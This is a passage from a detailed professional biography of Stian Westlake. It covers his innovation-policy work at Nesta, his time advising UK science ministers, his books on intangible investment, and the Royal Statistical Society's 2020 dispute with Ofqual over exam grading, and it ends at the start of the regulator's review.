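# Stian Westlake: a professional biography, from Nesta and science policy to the Economic and Social Research Council

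## Education, consulting and Nesta, to 2017

Stian Westlake is a British writer and official who works on innovation policy, meaning what governments do to help turn new ideas into products, services and growth. Since 2023 he has been executive chair of the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds social science research, data and training in the UK. The ESRC is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that has brought together the UK's research councils and Innovate UK, the business innovation funding agency, since April 2018. Before joining the ESRC, he ran the Royal Statistical Society (RSS), the UK's learned society and professional body for statisticians, founded in 1834. From 2009 to 2017 he worked at Nesta, a UK innovation foundation with a National Lottery endowment, where he headed the policy and research team that served as its think tank. Between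 Nesta and the RSS he advised three science ministers. He has also co-written two books on intangible investment, which is spending on lasting non-physical assets such as software, design and training.

In *We are a vital part of a nutritious breakfast*, an interview for the news service Research Agenda, Coe (2026) asked Westlake what gets him up in the morning. Westlake said it was the knowledge economy, or how people invest in ideas and how those ideas affect living standards. He added that the trouble with writing about a subject is that "occasionally someone asks you to do something about it".

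### Education and first jobs

Westlake has a first-class degree in history from Oxford and a master's in finance, with distinction, from London Business School. He also did graduate work in economics and government at Harvard as a Kennedy Memorial Scholar. These details come from *Stian Westlake*, a profile on the website of the Centre for Science and Policy, a University of Cambridge centre where he was once a policy fellow.

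He then became a consultant at McKinsey & Company, in Silicon Valley and London, working for public and private clients, mainly on healthcare, technology, and corporate and infrastructure finance. Profiles differ on how long he stayed. The Cambridge profile gives seven years, including one on secondment to the Treasury. CCA's *Stian Westlake* (2013), a profile from the Council of Canadian Academies, which had put him on an expert panel, gives five years and does not mention the Treasury. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Stian Westlake* lists "official at HM Treasury" apart from his McKinsey job, so some versions of his CV may count that year separately, but that would explain only one year of the two-year difference. None of the three profiles gives start and end dates for his time at McKinsey.

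At the Treasury he was a founder member of a unit that developed and reformed public-private partnerships, the contracts under which private firms finance, build or run public facilities. The unit also gave ministers financial and political advice. After McKinsey he moved to the Young Foundation, a London organisation that backs social ventures. There he made and managed investments in social enterprises and founded a health venture, Healthy Incentives.

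### The Vital Six Per Cent

Westlake joined Nesta in 2009, during a recession. His first major publication there, written with the economist Albert Bravo-Biosca, was *The Vital 6%* (October 2009). It examined what kind of business creates jobs, summarising two studies that Nesta had commissioned. The finding in its title came from *Measuring Business Growth* (Anyadike-Danes, Bonner and colleagues, 2009), for which Westlake wrote the foreword.

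The researchers used the OECD's definition of a high-growth firm, which is one that has at least ten employees at the start of a three-year period and expands its workforce by more than 20 per cent a year on average over that period. A firm that starts with ten employees needs at least 18 by the end to qualify. The data came from the Business Structure Database, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) register of all UK businesses. The team measured growth from 2002 to 2005 and from 2005 to 2008, and separately followed the 221,731 private firms that started in 1998.

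In the later period 11,530 firms met the definition, or 6 per cent of those with ten or more employees. They accounted for 1.3 million of the 2.4 million new jobs in established firms of that size, which is 54 per cent. The average high-growth firm went from about 60 employees to more than 170. If one also counts the jobs that very small businesses created, the share drops to 49.5 per cent over the whole six years, and to 43 per cent over the last three. So "half of new jobs" is a fair headline for 2002 to 2008, though it does depend on the years and on which firms go into the total. (On its web page Nesta garbled the result as "6 per cent of high growth companies". The high-growth companies are the 6 per cent.)

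Bravo-Biosca and Westlake concluded from this that government should put less effort into general support for start-ups and small firms, most of which stay small, and more into innovation and the few firms with the potential to expand. Of the 1998 start-ups, 62 per cent were gone within ten years, and only a tenth of the survivors had more than ten employees. They cited the second study, by researchers at the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, to answer the charge that this was a policy for an elite. Across 45 city-regions, a 5-percentage-point rise in high-growth firms' share of employment typically went with a 1-point rise in the local employment rate.

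The underlying study contains evidence of two difficulties. First, the database could not reliably separate firms that hired from firms that bought other firms, so a company that took over a rival with a hundred staff looked as if it had created a hundred jobs. Anyadike-Danes and colleagues said so in a footnote, and cited work on Finland in which 65 per cent of the jobs at high-growth firms came from the firms' own expansion. Second, high growth can be identified only afterwards. Just 7,239 of the 1998 start-ups had a year of it in their first decade, 2,776 had more than one, and fewer than a hundred had more than five. An official who wants to back the vital 6 per cent therefore has to guess which firms they will be. The authors' better advice was to improve conditions for any firm that wants to grow, through venture capital, government purchasing and fewer obstacles in tax and regulation,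 instead of trying to guess.

According to The Marketing Society's *High Growth Firms*, the prime minister echoed the argument of Nesta's report in a speech on growth in January 2011, calling high-growth businesses "giants of the future". He may have got the idea elsewhere, since economists had been making similar points about American firms since the 1980s.

### The Innovation Index

If innovation made firms grow, it needed to be measured, and the official figures did this poorly. Apart from software, the national accounts did not treat spending on innovation as investment. A bakery's purchase of a van counted as investment, but the same money spent on a new product design or on retraining staff counted as a running cost. Public debate relied instead on research and development (R&D) spending, which suits manufacturers with laboratories but misses most of what a bank or software company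 does.

Nesta's *Innovation Index 2009* was a pilot attempt to measure investment in innovation beyond R&D. It covered seven kinds of investment in knowledge, including R&D, design, training, organisational improvement, brands and copyright. For design, the researchers counted what firms bought from outside and estimated the hours that firms' own employees spent on it. One example was a range of Bird's Eye frozen ready meals, which relied on food science but also on packaging that let the food steam properly and a good deal of marketing to persuade shoppers to pay more. On this wider measure, British businesses invested £133 billion in innovation in 2007, about 14 per cent of private sector output, and R&D made up only 11 per cent of that investment.

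Three years later Goodridge, Haskel and Wallis (2012) updated the figures, estimating intangible investment in 2009 at £124.2 billion, compared with £92.7 billion for tangible assets like buildings and machines. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College, later wrote the two books with Westlake.

The Index's most quoted claim is that innovation produced about two-thirds of private sector productivity growth between 2000 and 2007. This claim needs more caution than the investment totals because it relies on growth accounting, in which economists estimate how much growth comes from better-educated workers, more equipment and so on, and call the unexplained remainder total factor productivity. When Nesta later charted a similar figure, 63 per cent, it labelled this remainder "wider benefits of innovation" and added it to the measured investment in innovation. That is a defensible reading,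 but the remainder also includes anything else the accounts don't measure.

Westlake also deserves less personal credit for the Index than his professional profiles suggest. The Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS Chief Executive appointed* includes it among the initiatives that his team launched "under his leadership", in partnership with the ONS. The Cambridge profile has almost the same sentence, so the two can hardly be treated as independent sources. The government had asked Nesta for an index in a 2008 White Paper, and the pilot of November 2009 came after 18 months of work, so the project was under way before he joined. He led the team when the results came out and through the later editions.

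### Plan I

By 2012 the British debate about the economy had settled into two camps. Supporters of Plan A, austerity, argued that cutting public spending and reducing the deficit would bring back private investment. Supporters of Plan B wanted stimulus because they believed cuts reduced demand and so made the slump worse. Nesta's *Plan I* (the I stands for innovation) accepted that the dispute mattered but argued that neither camp had explained where long-run growth would come from.

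Nesta argued in the report that British business had stopped investing in new ideas well before the banks failed. Between 2000 and 2007 investment in innovation levelled off, firms piled up cash, and their spending on fixed assets shifted from technology towards property. Nesta called it an age of "cash and concrete". The capital that businesses raised on UK markets rose by 355 per cent between 1998 and 2007, while their investment in innovation rose by only 54 per cent. Because the problem predated the crisis, Nesta could answer the obvious objection from supporters of Plan B, that firms had cut back after 2008 for lack of customers. Nesta was less consistent about the size of the recent fall. In the report it said innovation investment had dropped by as much as £24 billion "last year", but in the press release it described £24 billion as the decline since 2008.

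The plan had twelve sets of proposals, including:

- a £200 million fund to invest alongside private backers in early-stage companies;
- the £2–4 billion that the government expected from auctioning 4G mobile spectrum, to go to science, technology and innovation;
- £1 billion of government purchasing from innovative businesses;
- a £25 million prize fund for solving big technological problems;
- looser planning rules around clusters of innovative firms, and easier immigration for skilled graduates and entrepreneurs.

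Nesta said the plan would cost taxpayers nothing extra and add nothing to the deficit, because it would redirect existing spending and use the auction money. That made it easy for either side to adopt. But it was not quite neutral for the public finances, because auction money spent on science could not be used to pay down debt.

Coe dated the report to 2013, and Westlake repeated that year in his answer, but it came out in 2012. The text has a 2012 copyright line and promises another publication for "early in 2013". Nesta released it with a YouGov poll of 783 business leaders conducted from 31 August to 6 September 2012, and ScienceGuide's *Innovation’s steady course… downward* (2012) still described it as forthcoming on 6 September. Coe's "you wrote a report" is also a little imprecise, since Nesta published *Plan I* under its own name and its chief executive, Geoff Mulgan, spoke for it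 at the launch. Westlake did present the argument himself in a talk reported in agendaNi's *Plan I for innovation*. He called for prioritising support for "ambitious" start-ups over start-ups in general, and for designated areas where firms could try out technologies such as self-driving cars.

In 2026 Westlake said that people had mostly listened. At the time he and a few others had felt like "voices in the desert", and the government's interest in innovation amounted to some Conservative advisers spending time around the technology firms of east London. The subject had since become mainstream, he said, pointing to Theresa May's commitment to raise R&D spending to 2.4 per cent of GDP, a run of good spending settlements for public research, and a later interest in how the money is spent, which includes his own work on metascience, the study of how science is funded and done. But the economy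 was still not growing as it could, and in some ways the gap with the United States had widened.

Coe pressed Westlake on the fact that R&D spending had risen over a decade while productivity stayed flat. Westlake admitted he had no "strong research-based answer". His intuition was that things would have been worse without the money, and that research funding needs to be accompanied by other things, such as planning and land-use rules that let firms build, and finance that lets them expand. *Plan I* had already included both. By his account, then, the programme's call for more research spending was taken up, but much of the rest has yet to be.

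### Evidence and trials

Nesta also asked whether policies meant to help people and firms worked. The Alliance for Useful Evidence, which according to Arts Evidence's *Alliance for Useful Evidence* began in October 2012, was a partnership of Nesta, the Big Lottery Fund and the ESRC, the council that Westlake would later run. Its founders were concerned that good research on social policy often existed but officials took no account of it. The Alliance held events, published guidance and ran a free network. CommunityNI's *Alliance for Useful Evidence* put the membership at more than 1,800 people from government, universities, charities, business and councils. This figure shows the network's reach but is little evidence that it changed anyone's decisions. Jonathan Breckon directed the Alliance day to day from 2012 to 2021.

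The Innovation Growth Lab, which began in October 2014 under Bravo-Biosca, funded experiments. Governments spend billions on grants, advice and incubators for new companies, usually without testing them first. The Lab used randomised controlled trials, as in medicine, assigning some firms to a scheme at random and comparing them with firms left out. At the launch, Nesta said the first questions would include whether incubators help start-ups survive and whether the layout of a science campus affects innovation.

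Nesta had already been disappointed by one such trial, in which it gave small firms Creative Credits to spend on services from creative businesses. At first the firms innovated and sold more, but twelve months after the project ended Nesta found no significant difference between them and the control groups. A simple before-and-after survey would probably have made the scheme look successful.

In a trial funded by the Lab, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2020, *“Confused” or “unimaginative”?*) gave three months of training to 250 people in Italy who were starting businesses. A randomly chosen half learned to work like scientists, with a clear problem, a theory of why their idea should succeed, and tests that could prove it wrong. The rest learned the usual way to develop a business idea. Over 14 months, the founders trained in the scientific method were more likely to close their businesses,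 so an agency that judged its programmes by start-up survival would have counted the training as a failure. But they also earned more revenue on average and changed direction in a more focused way. Camuffo and colleagues see the closures as a benefit, because many founders misjudge what an idea is worth and the training helped them drop bad ones sooner.

The Lab continued after Westlake left Nesta. By 2024 it had launched more than 70 field experiments in 28 countries, according to the Sloan Foundation (2024), one of its funders.

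### The robot economy

In June 2014 Nesta published *Our Work Here Is Done*, a collection of essays on automation edited by Westlake. His introduction (Westlake, 2014) begins with what he calls the Robot Hypothesis, that machines are learning to do work that only people could do, and that this destroys jobs and makes the rich richer and the poor poorer. His definition of robots included self-service checkouts and software that reads x-rays or translates into Chinese. He cited an estimate from Oxford University that technology might eventually replace 47 per cent of American jobs and 36 per cent of British ones.

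Sceptics had said that new jobs always replace old ones, that inequality comes from politics, and that people had been predicting the end of work since the Luddites. Westlake accepted much of this, but argued that technology could still be a cause of inequality alongside politics, and that the failure of past predictions did not show that the current ones were wrong.

Westlake himself thought the danger for Britain was having too few robots. Since 2008, employment had recovered quickly while wages fell and productivity barely changed. Following Ryan Avent of *The Economist*, a contributor to the book, he read this as a sign that firms were hiring cheap workers when they should have been buying machines. In his view, the country had avoided automation by accident and was poorer for it. Nesta's press release quoted him as saying, "We need more robots, and fast". His reading is plausible, but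 the introduction does not test it against other explanations for weak productivity, such as low demand or trouble in the banks.

Most of the essay is about what government should do. To increase automation, Westlake wanted investors with longer horizons, including a public development bank on the German model if necessary, and places to test new systems, such as artificial intelligence for medical diagnosis, under temporary rules. For people whose jobs would be automated, he wanted schools to teach children to make things with technology, and government to adopt industrial strategies for care and the creative industries, where he expected human skills to stay in demand. Care still looks like a sound choice, but creative work looks less safe now that software can write prose and produce images.

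He was cautious about using a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, to share the gains from automation, because so many people's sense of worth depends on work. He preferred to spread ownership through wider pension saving, which would give most people shares in the companies that own the robots. If the gains were large enough, the state could also build up a national fund and pay citizens a dividend from it, as Alaska does with oil money. He accepted that some uses of automation might be harmful overall, and gave fixed-odds betting terminals and high-frequency trading as cases to watch.

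### Credit for three government schemes

The Cambridge profile credits Westlake with three successes in influencing policy, "all of which Government adopted and funded": the Innovation Investment Fund, the Centre for Challenge Prizes and the Business Finance Partnership. Other records support parts of this.

The best documented is the UK Innovation Investment Fund, which the government announced in June 2009. It put £150 million of public money into private venture capital funds that invested in technology companies. *Reshaping the UK economy*, a Nesta report by Pierrakis and Westlake (2009), called for public investment in high-growth companies. In Buyouts' *UK Government launches VC fund-of-funds*, Simon Walker, then head of the venture capital industry's trade association, said that ministers had accepted a model for which his association had campaigned "for more than two years", with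 recent support from others, including Nesta. Nesta therefore backed the scheme, but the campaign for it began before Westlake arrived. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills credited the scheme to its science minister, Lord Drayson. The government hoped the fund would reach £1 billion over ten years, but CEEDR's *Early Assessment of the UK Innovation Investment Fund* (2012), by researchers at Middlesex University, recorded a total of £330 million at final closing. Even so, 13 of the 16 companies the researchers interviewed said that without the fund their projects would have been smaller, slower or abandoned.

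The Centre for Challenge Prizes, which designs competitions that reward whoever solves a set problem, was a Nesta venture from the start. The business department announced it in a strategy paper, and David Willetts, the science minister, spoke at the launch alongside Mulgan. Nesta traces its prize work to the Big Green Challenge of 2008, a year before Westlake joined, and says that its research into prizes inspired the 2012 launch. Westlake's department would have been responsible for that research, so he probably contributed, but neither account names him.

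The profile's claim about the Business Finance Partnership remains unverified, which does not count against Westlake. The partnership was a Treasury scheme that channelled public money to companies through lenders other than the big banks.

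## Adviser to three science ministers and co-author of two books

In January 2017, according to Research Professional News, Westlake moved from Nesta to Whitehall as policy adviser to Jo Johnson, who had been minister of state for universities and science since May 2015. Johnson moved to the Department for Transport on 9 January 2018, and Sam Gyimah replaced him that day. Gyimah resigned on 30 November because he could not support Theresa May's Brexit deal, and Chris Skidmore took over on 5 December. Westlake advised all three ministers and left in 2019.

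Westlake was a policy adviser, a less well-known kind of political appointee than a special adviser. Nick Hillman, who had been a special adviser to an earlier universities minister, explained the difference in Times Higher Education's *Sam Gyimah’s second adviser shows trend for ‘loyalty’ jobs* (2018). Special advisers may be more political, and they usually lose their jobs when their minister moves on. Policy advisers have fixed-term contracts, which helps to explain how Westlake outlasted two ministers. He advised on science and innovation. When Gyimah hired Diana Beech as a second adviser, for higher education, the Department for Education said her post was in the Civil Service but did not say whether Westlake's was.

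His influence is harder to establish. *Stian Westlake*, a short profile published in 2017 by the higher education website Wonkhe, credited him with influence on most of Johnson's interventions in science and research and welcomed the choice of "a wonk rather than a party ideologue". A year later, Wonkhe's *Diana Beech & Stian Westlake* said that Gyimah had needed to keep him for continuity, and that the two had already worked together on a report on banking reform. Both profiles are gossip from people who followed the department closely, and neither names a decision that he shaped. Westlake hasn't named one either. He told Coe in 2026 that the job was one of several chances to put his ideas into practice, and that "you learn a lot trying to do this stuff for real".

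### The launch of UKRI

Johnson's largest reform was already before Parliament when Westlake arrived. The Higher Education and Research Bill, introduced in May 2016, became law in April 2017 and created UKRI, which opened on 1 April 2018. UKRI took in the seven research councils, Innovate UK and a new body called Research England, and had a budget of more than £6 billion. Each of the nine councils would have an executive chair, who combined the old jobs of chair and chief executive. Johnson gave the ESRC post to Jennifer Rubin in October 2017, according to the UK government's *Science Minister announces new ESRC Executive Chair Designate and UKRI Innovation Champion*. Rubin was the first to hold the job, which Westlake has now. He was working for Johnson at the time, but nothing connects him with the choice.

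The case for a single body was that it could fund research that crossed the boundaries between councils. In *Sir John Kingman reflections on his time as UKRI Chair*, Kingman, its first chair, listed several such funds, including the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund and the Future Leaders Fellowships. He judged that they would probably have been impossible under the old structure, though he was assessing his own organisation. He also said that UKRI's budget in 2021 was 7 per cent higher in real terms than the one it had inherited, even after a difficult round of cuts.

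Another founding ambition was for UKRI to act as a "strategic brain", able to work out where public money for research does most good. Westlake returned to this in a seminar at University College London in September 2025. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Building a Strategic Brain for UK Research*, he said UKRI still needed a better view of the research landscape and better ways to track what its grants achieve. It had decades of grant data and had left much of it unused.

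### The 2.4 per cent target

In November 2017 the government promised to work with industry to raise R&D spending from about 1.7 per cent of GDP to 2.4 per cent by 2027. The UK government's *Record boost to R&D and new transport fund* put the possible increase at up to £80 billion over ten years, and committed an extra £2.3 billion of public money for 2021/22. The target covered private as well as public spending, so ministers also had to persuade businesses to spend more.

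The figure came from Theresa May's 2017 election manifesto, and nobody has credited Westlake with it. It was not especially bold. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI) pointed out that Tony Blair had aimed for 2.5 per cent in 2004, and that 2.4 per cent would only bring Britain to about the average for the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. The government's longer-term goal was 3 per cent. In a speech in May 2019, Skidmore said Britain would need up to 260,000 more researchers to hit the targets, an increase of about half, according to Research Professional News' *Call for better working conditions as science minister starts push*.

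In September 2022, the ONS announced that it had been undercounting business R&D, and raised its estimate for 2018 from £25 billion to around £40 billion. ONS officials explained why in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022). They had sent the R&D survey only to firms that had already reported doing R&D in another ONS survey. Those other surveys always included large firms but seldom small ones, so the ONS missed many of the small firms that did R&D. It had also counted each firm in the sample as representing only itself, while the new method counted it as representing similar firms too.

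The science minister George Freeman later told MPs, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Research* (2023), that R&D had reached 2.6 to 2.7 per cent of GDP in 2019 on the revised data. Britain had passed the target within two years of setting it, but ministers kept calling for the country to meet it for almost three more years.

Westlake, by then chief executive of the RSS, gave evidence at the same hearing. He said it was "incredibly bad luck" that the revision had brought the figure up to the target just before a budget statement. He and others in science policy had feared that the Treasury would use it as a pretext for cuts, but the cuts did not come. He reminded the committee that the aim had always been to go beyond the average. Its chair, Greg Clark, had himself published the 3 per cent goal as business secretary.

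Westlake also found the new figures encouraging, because they showed that each pound of public research money went with more private spending than anyone had thought. Clark asked whether they might instead show that small firms had been doing research without much help from the state. Westlake conceded that "leverage" was a simplistic idea, and cited work by Richard Jones and Tom Forth, who had found that small firms in Manchester relied on government less directly, through skilled workers and tax credits. Clark had the stronger argument, because the revision changed only the ratio of private to public spending, which cannot show that one caused the other.

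By 2024 R&D spending was £79.4 billion, or 2.71 per cent of GDP, according to the ONS's *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK* (2026). That is well above the target but no higher than the OECD average, which has also risen, to 2.72 per cent.

In the 2026 interview Westlake called May's commitment "a little bit iconic" because it put the quantity of spending first. He named metascience and ARIA, the agency the government set up to fund high-risk research, as signs of the later interest in how government spends the money. The history of the target lends some support to this change of emphasis, since Britain passed 2.4 per cent mainly because of a better survey.

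### Capitalism without Capital

Westlake's first book with Jonathan Haskel, *Capitalism without Capital*, came out in November 2017, while Westlake was working for Johnson. It grew out of the kind of measurement they had both worked on for Nesta's Innovation Index. In a 2019 speech published by the Bank of England, also called *Capitalism without capital*, Haskel explained the title by saying that leading technology companies own very little of what accountants count as capital. By 2013 the major developed countries were investing £1.10 in intangible assets for every £1 in tangible ones, according to Bruegel's *Economy of Intangibles*.

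Haskel and Westlake's main claim in the book is that this matters for more than bookkeeping, because intangible assets behave differently from machines and buildings. They identify four properties: scalability, sunkenness, spillovers and synergies. A review in *Public Sector Economics* illustrates scalability with a company's staff-management software, which can also illustrate the other three.

Suppose a hotel chain writes a program to plan staff shifts. The program is scalable, because the chain can use it in two hotels or two hundred at little extra cost, whereas each new hotel needs its own beds and boilers. Its cost is also sunk. If the chain goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell the buildings, but few buyers will want a program written around one company's way of working. The program has spillovers, meaning benefits to people who did not pay for it, since a rival can copy the general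 idea or hire the programmers. It also has synergies, because it is worth more alongside other assets, such as good booking data and managers trained to act on its forecasts.

None of the four properties is unique to intangibles. A railway tunnel is also hard to sell, and a new station raises the value of nearby shops. The claim is that intangibles have these properties to a greater degree, which is more persuasive for software than for staff training, which a firm can't simply copy to another thousand employees.

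In *Productivity and secular stagnation in the intangible economy*, Haskel and Westlake (2018) applied the argument to a puzzle about rich economies. Extremely low interest rates and high profits should have encouraged firms to invest, yet investment and productivity growth were weak. The gap between a small group of very productive firms and the rest had also widened.

Scalability and synergies help to explain the gap. A firm with a good program can use it across a huge business, and one that already has data, a brand and skilled engineers can do more with each new idea, including other people's. Weaker rivals can see that the leader may get much of the benefit of their investment, so they invest less and fall further behind. The economist Arnold Kling, who recommended the book in a review for Econlib, extended this to people and places, arguing that the founders, investors and home cities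 of the winning firms grow rich while failed start-ups and older companies lose what they had.

The explanation for slow growth depends more on spillovers. The authors argue that because intangible investment grew more slowly after the financial crisis, firms produced fewer ideas for others to borrow, and productivity suffered across the economy, including in firms that had not cut back.

This second step is less secure. Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and colleagues later found that the direct contribution of intangible capital to growth largely held up after the crisis, except in Japan. If so, most of the slowdown attributed to intangibles must have come through weaker spillovers. Economists can't observe spillovers directly, so they infer them from total factor productivity, the same unexplained remainder that made the Innovation Index's headline claim uncertain.

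Reviews were mostly positive. In *What's New About Capitalism?*, Syverson (2018) called the book an excellent introduction for academics, policymakers and business people, though he added that economists still had much to learn about intangible capital. Bill Gates also praised the book.

### Restarting the Future

In *Restarting the Future* (2022), Haskel and Westlake tried to explain why the growth of intangible investment had slowed and what governments could do about it. They argued that institutions, meaning the laws, organisations and habits that let people do business with one another, had not kept up. Many of these institutions, such as banks, patent offices and planning systems, had developed for an economy of factories and machines. Haskel said of these institutions in The European's *Fixing our intangible economy*: "They have taken us a long way, but they now need reform."

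Bank lending is their clearest case. A bank that lends to a manufacturer can take the factory as security. The hotel chain's program would be poor security, because its cost is sunk, and a young software company may have nothing else to offer. Such firms need investors who take shares and accept the risk of losing everything. But many tax systems favour debt by letting companies deduct interest payments, but not dividends, from their taxable profits. Haskel and Westlake proposed ending that advantage and changing the rules that discourage pension funds and insurers from investing in young companies.

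They also proposed planning reform. Spillovers and synergies are strongest where people can meet easily, so crowded, expensive cities are more valuable to an intangible economy, but planning rules stop them from growing. Since residents tend to oppose new building, the authors suggested letting the people on a street vote to allow denser development there and share in the profit. Finance and planning had both appeared in *Plan I* ten years earlier, but the book has a much fuller account of why they should matter.

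Herman Mark Schwartz, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, disagrees with Haskel and Westlake about the obstacles to growth, which he thinks come from the successful intangible firms themselves. In *Accounting for intangibles*, Schwartz (2023) argues that an idea earns a profit only when the law gives somebody the right to exclude others from it, and that large companies use this right to protect their monopolies. They sue rivals over patents, buy possible competitors and copy those that refuse to sell, as Meta did with Snapchat's main features. He therefore thinks spillovers are rarer than Haskel and Westlake suppose, because the leading firms suppress them.

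Schwartz supports this with data on the profits of listed American companies. Between 2010 and 2018, 35 firms with valuable patents, copyrights and brands made 16.7 per cent of the total profits of profitable companies, up from 10.4 per cent for a similar group in the previous decade. But the equivalent share in the 1990s was already 13.5 per cent, and his measure of overall inequality in profits was slightly lower in the 2010s than in either earlier period. The figures also cannot establish that legal monopoly was the cause, because scalable assets would also concentrate profits in a few firms without any lawsuits.

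Haskel and Westlake had answered part of this in the book, where they rejected rising monopoly power as a rival explanation. The usual evidence for it is that companies' prices exceed their costs by more than they once did. Haskel and Westlake reply that this rise disappears once intangible investment counts as a cost. If a firm sells something for £100 that costs £60 to make, its margin looks like £40, but if it also spent £25 on software and design, the margin is only £15.

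Schwartz finds this unconvincing, and it doesn't address his point about lawsuits and takeovers, since a company can keep rivals out of its market without earning an unusual margin. Haskel and Westlake's view implies that better finance should produce more challengers to the leading firms. But if Schwartz is right, the leaders will buy or sue many of those challengers, and governments would do better to start with patent law and takeovers.

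## Chief executive of the Royal Statistical Society, 2020 to 2023

In April 2020 the Royal Statistical Society announced that Westlake would become its chief executive in July. Hetan Shah had run the society for eight years before leaving for the British Academy, and Nicola Emmerson, its director of membership and professional affairs, had filled in since February. Westlake's degrees were in history and finance, not statistics. In the announcement, the society's president, Deborah Ashby, praised his experience of advising government and his work at Nesta on large policy and data projects.

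How much credit Westlake can take for the RSS's work depends on how the society divides it. The chief executive manages the staff and daily business. The fellows elect a council, and the president and vice-presidents have authority to speak for the society. Volunteer members do much of its expert work. Westlake held the post for almost three years, during which he and Haskel also published *Restarting the Future*.

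### Grades without exams

The government cancelled the summer's school exams on 18 March 2020 because of Covid-19. Ministers still wanted students to receive grades, in roughly the same proportions as in other years. In England, Ofqual, the exams regulator, was responsible for arranging this.

Ofqual asked schools and colleges for the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the students. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that research suggests teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their results, and tend to predict too generously. If Ofqual had accepted the teachers' grades, the share of A-level entries with an A* would have risen from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a year. It therefore used a statistical model to decide how many of each grade a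 school should get, and the teachers' ranking to decide who got them. The model started from the school's past results in the subject, then adjusted them if the current students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.

In an invented example, an A-level history class has 20 students. In past years 10 per cent of the school's history students got an A, 30 per cent a B, 40 per cent a C and 20 per cent a D, and this year's students did about as well at GCSE as the earlier ones. The model therefore gives the class two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. Their teacher had proposed four As, seven Bs, seven Cs and two Ds. The top two students in the ranking keep their As, but the third and fourth drop to a B, the ninth to eleventh drop from B to C, and the 17th and 18th drop from C to D. Seven of the 20 therefore get a lower grade than their teacher proposed. Even the best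 student in the class cannot get an A*, because nobody at the school has got one before.

The student ranked eighth gets a B and the one ranked ninth gets a C, though the teacher may have struggled to tell them apart. The RSS had warned Ofqual about this in the spring. Rankings are least certain in the middle of a class, and a school's results can vary a lot from year to year. The RSS also thought that a student's earlier results might have helped to set their grade, whereas Ofqual used them only to judge the class as a whole. It did not want Ofqual simply to accept the teachers' grades, which, like Ofqual, it expected to be generous.

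When a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because no model can predict reliably for so few students. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, admitted to the House of Commons Education Committee in September 2020 that this had helped private schools. He added that the adjustments as a whole had still reduced those schools' advantage compared with the teachers' unadjusted grades.

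A-level results came out on 13 August. In England the model had lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades, according to Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020). Most of these went down by one grade, but 3.3 per cent of all grades went down by two and 0.2 per cent by three. Only about 2 per cent went up. The overall results were still better than in 2019, with 27.6 per cent of entries at A or A*, up from 25.2 per cent, but some students had lost university places. Students protested, and on 17 August the government announced that the teachers' grades would stand.

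### The confidentiality agreement

In April, Sharon Witherspoon, the RSS's vice-president for education and statistical literacy, had written to Ofqual about the statistical difficulties and proposed two experts for an advisory group. Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row* named them as Guy Nason of Imperial College and Paula Williamson of the University of Liverpool. Ofqual said it could consider them only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. On 13 May the RSS asked about the terms and whether Ofqual would keep minutes that people could obtain under freedom of information law. Ofqual replied 51 days later, on 3 July. Westlake was only then taking up his job, so he inherited the dispute.

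It became public in August. On 14 August Ashby and Witherspoon wrote to the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which oversees official statistics, to ask for a review of the grading models. In the letter, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) said that the agreement would have barred its experts for several years from commenting "in any way" on which model Ofqual chose. It also said it had never received an official response to its questions.

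On 21 August, Taylor denied both points in a letter that Ofqual (2020) published along with the agreement. He said that members of the advisory group could comment on anything Ofqual had made public, and that Ofqual had published details of the model on results day. Confidentiality, he said, was meant to let people speak freely and look at sensitive data. He accused the RSS of causing "widespread misunderstanding and suspicion" and asked it to correct the impression.

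Westlake responded for the RSS on BBC radio. According to Tes' *Ofqual grades gagging clause defence dubbed desperate*, he called Ofqual's defence "pretty desperate stuff" and said he had shown the agreement to a lawyer, who found it "very widely drafted". The statisticians could not have known, when they signed, what Ofqual would later publish. Ofqual eventually published the method, but not the minutes or the reasoning behind the trade-offs. As Civil Service World's *A-Level row* reported, Westlake said the RSS had been "perfectly happy" to promise that nobody would leak discussions during the period of the meetings. It objected to the five-year ban.

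The agreement's wording partly supports both sides. Ofqual's *Non Disclosure Agreement* (2020), dated 31 March, required signatories to keep secret for five years any information "of whatever kind" about Ofqual that they received for the project, unless Ofqual agreed otherwise in writing. It did not cover information that became public by another route or that they worked out independently. Nason and Williamson could therefore have criticised the published model, as Taylor said, and the phrase "in any way" in the first RSS letter went too far. Westlake was right, however, that they could not have revealed why Ofqual chose that model if they had learned the reason in the meetings and Ofqual had kept it private. In a further letter on 24 August, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) accepted the first point and relied on the second, arguing that an expert who had signed could not have discussed,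 for example, who set the limit on grade inflation, or how.

Another clause, which neither side mentioned in its letters, barred signatories from disclosing even their involvement in the project without Ofqual's written consent. This is hard to reconcile with Taylor's assurance that they could comment generally on the process.

Ofqual had replied to the RSS by email on 3 July, but the RSS said that the email offered only general assurances and did not deal with the terms. Westlake's phrase, "a partial response", is fairer than the claim in the first letter. Ofqual also had outside advice. Michelle Meadows, its director of strategy and research, told the Education Committee that the advisory group had ten members, one of whom also sat on the RSS's education policy group. The RSS thought that too few of the ten were independent of government and the regulators.

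### The regulator's review

The Office for Statistics Regulation agreed to a review on 18 August, though it would not look at individual results. Four senior figures oversaw the technical side, including David Spiegelhalter, who was also co-chairing the RSS's Covid-19 Task Force. The resulting report, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), covered the separate models used in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

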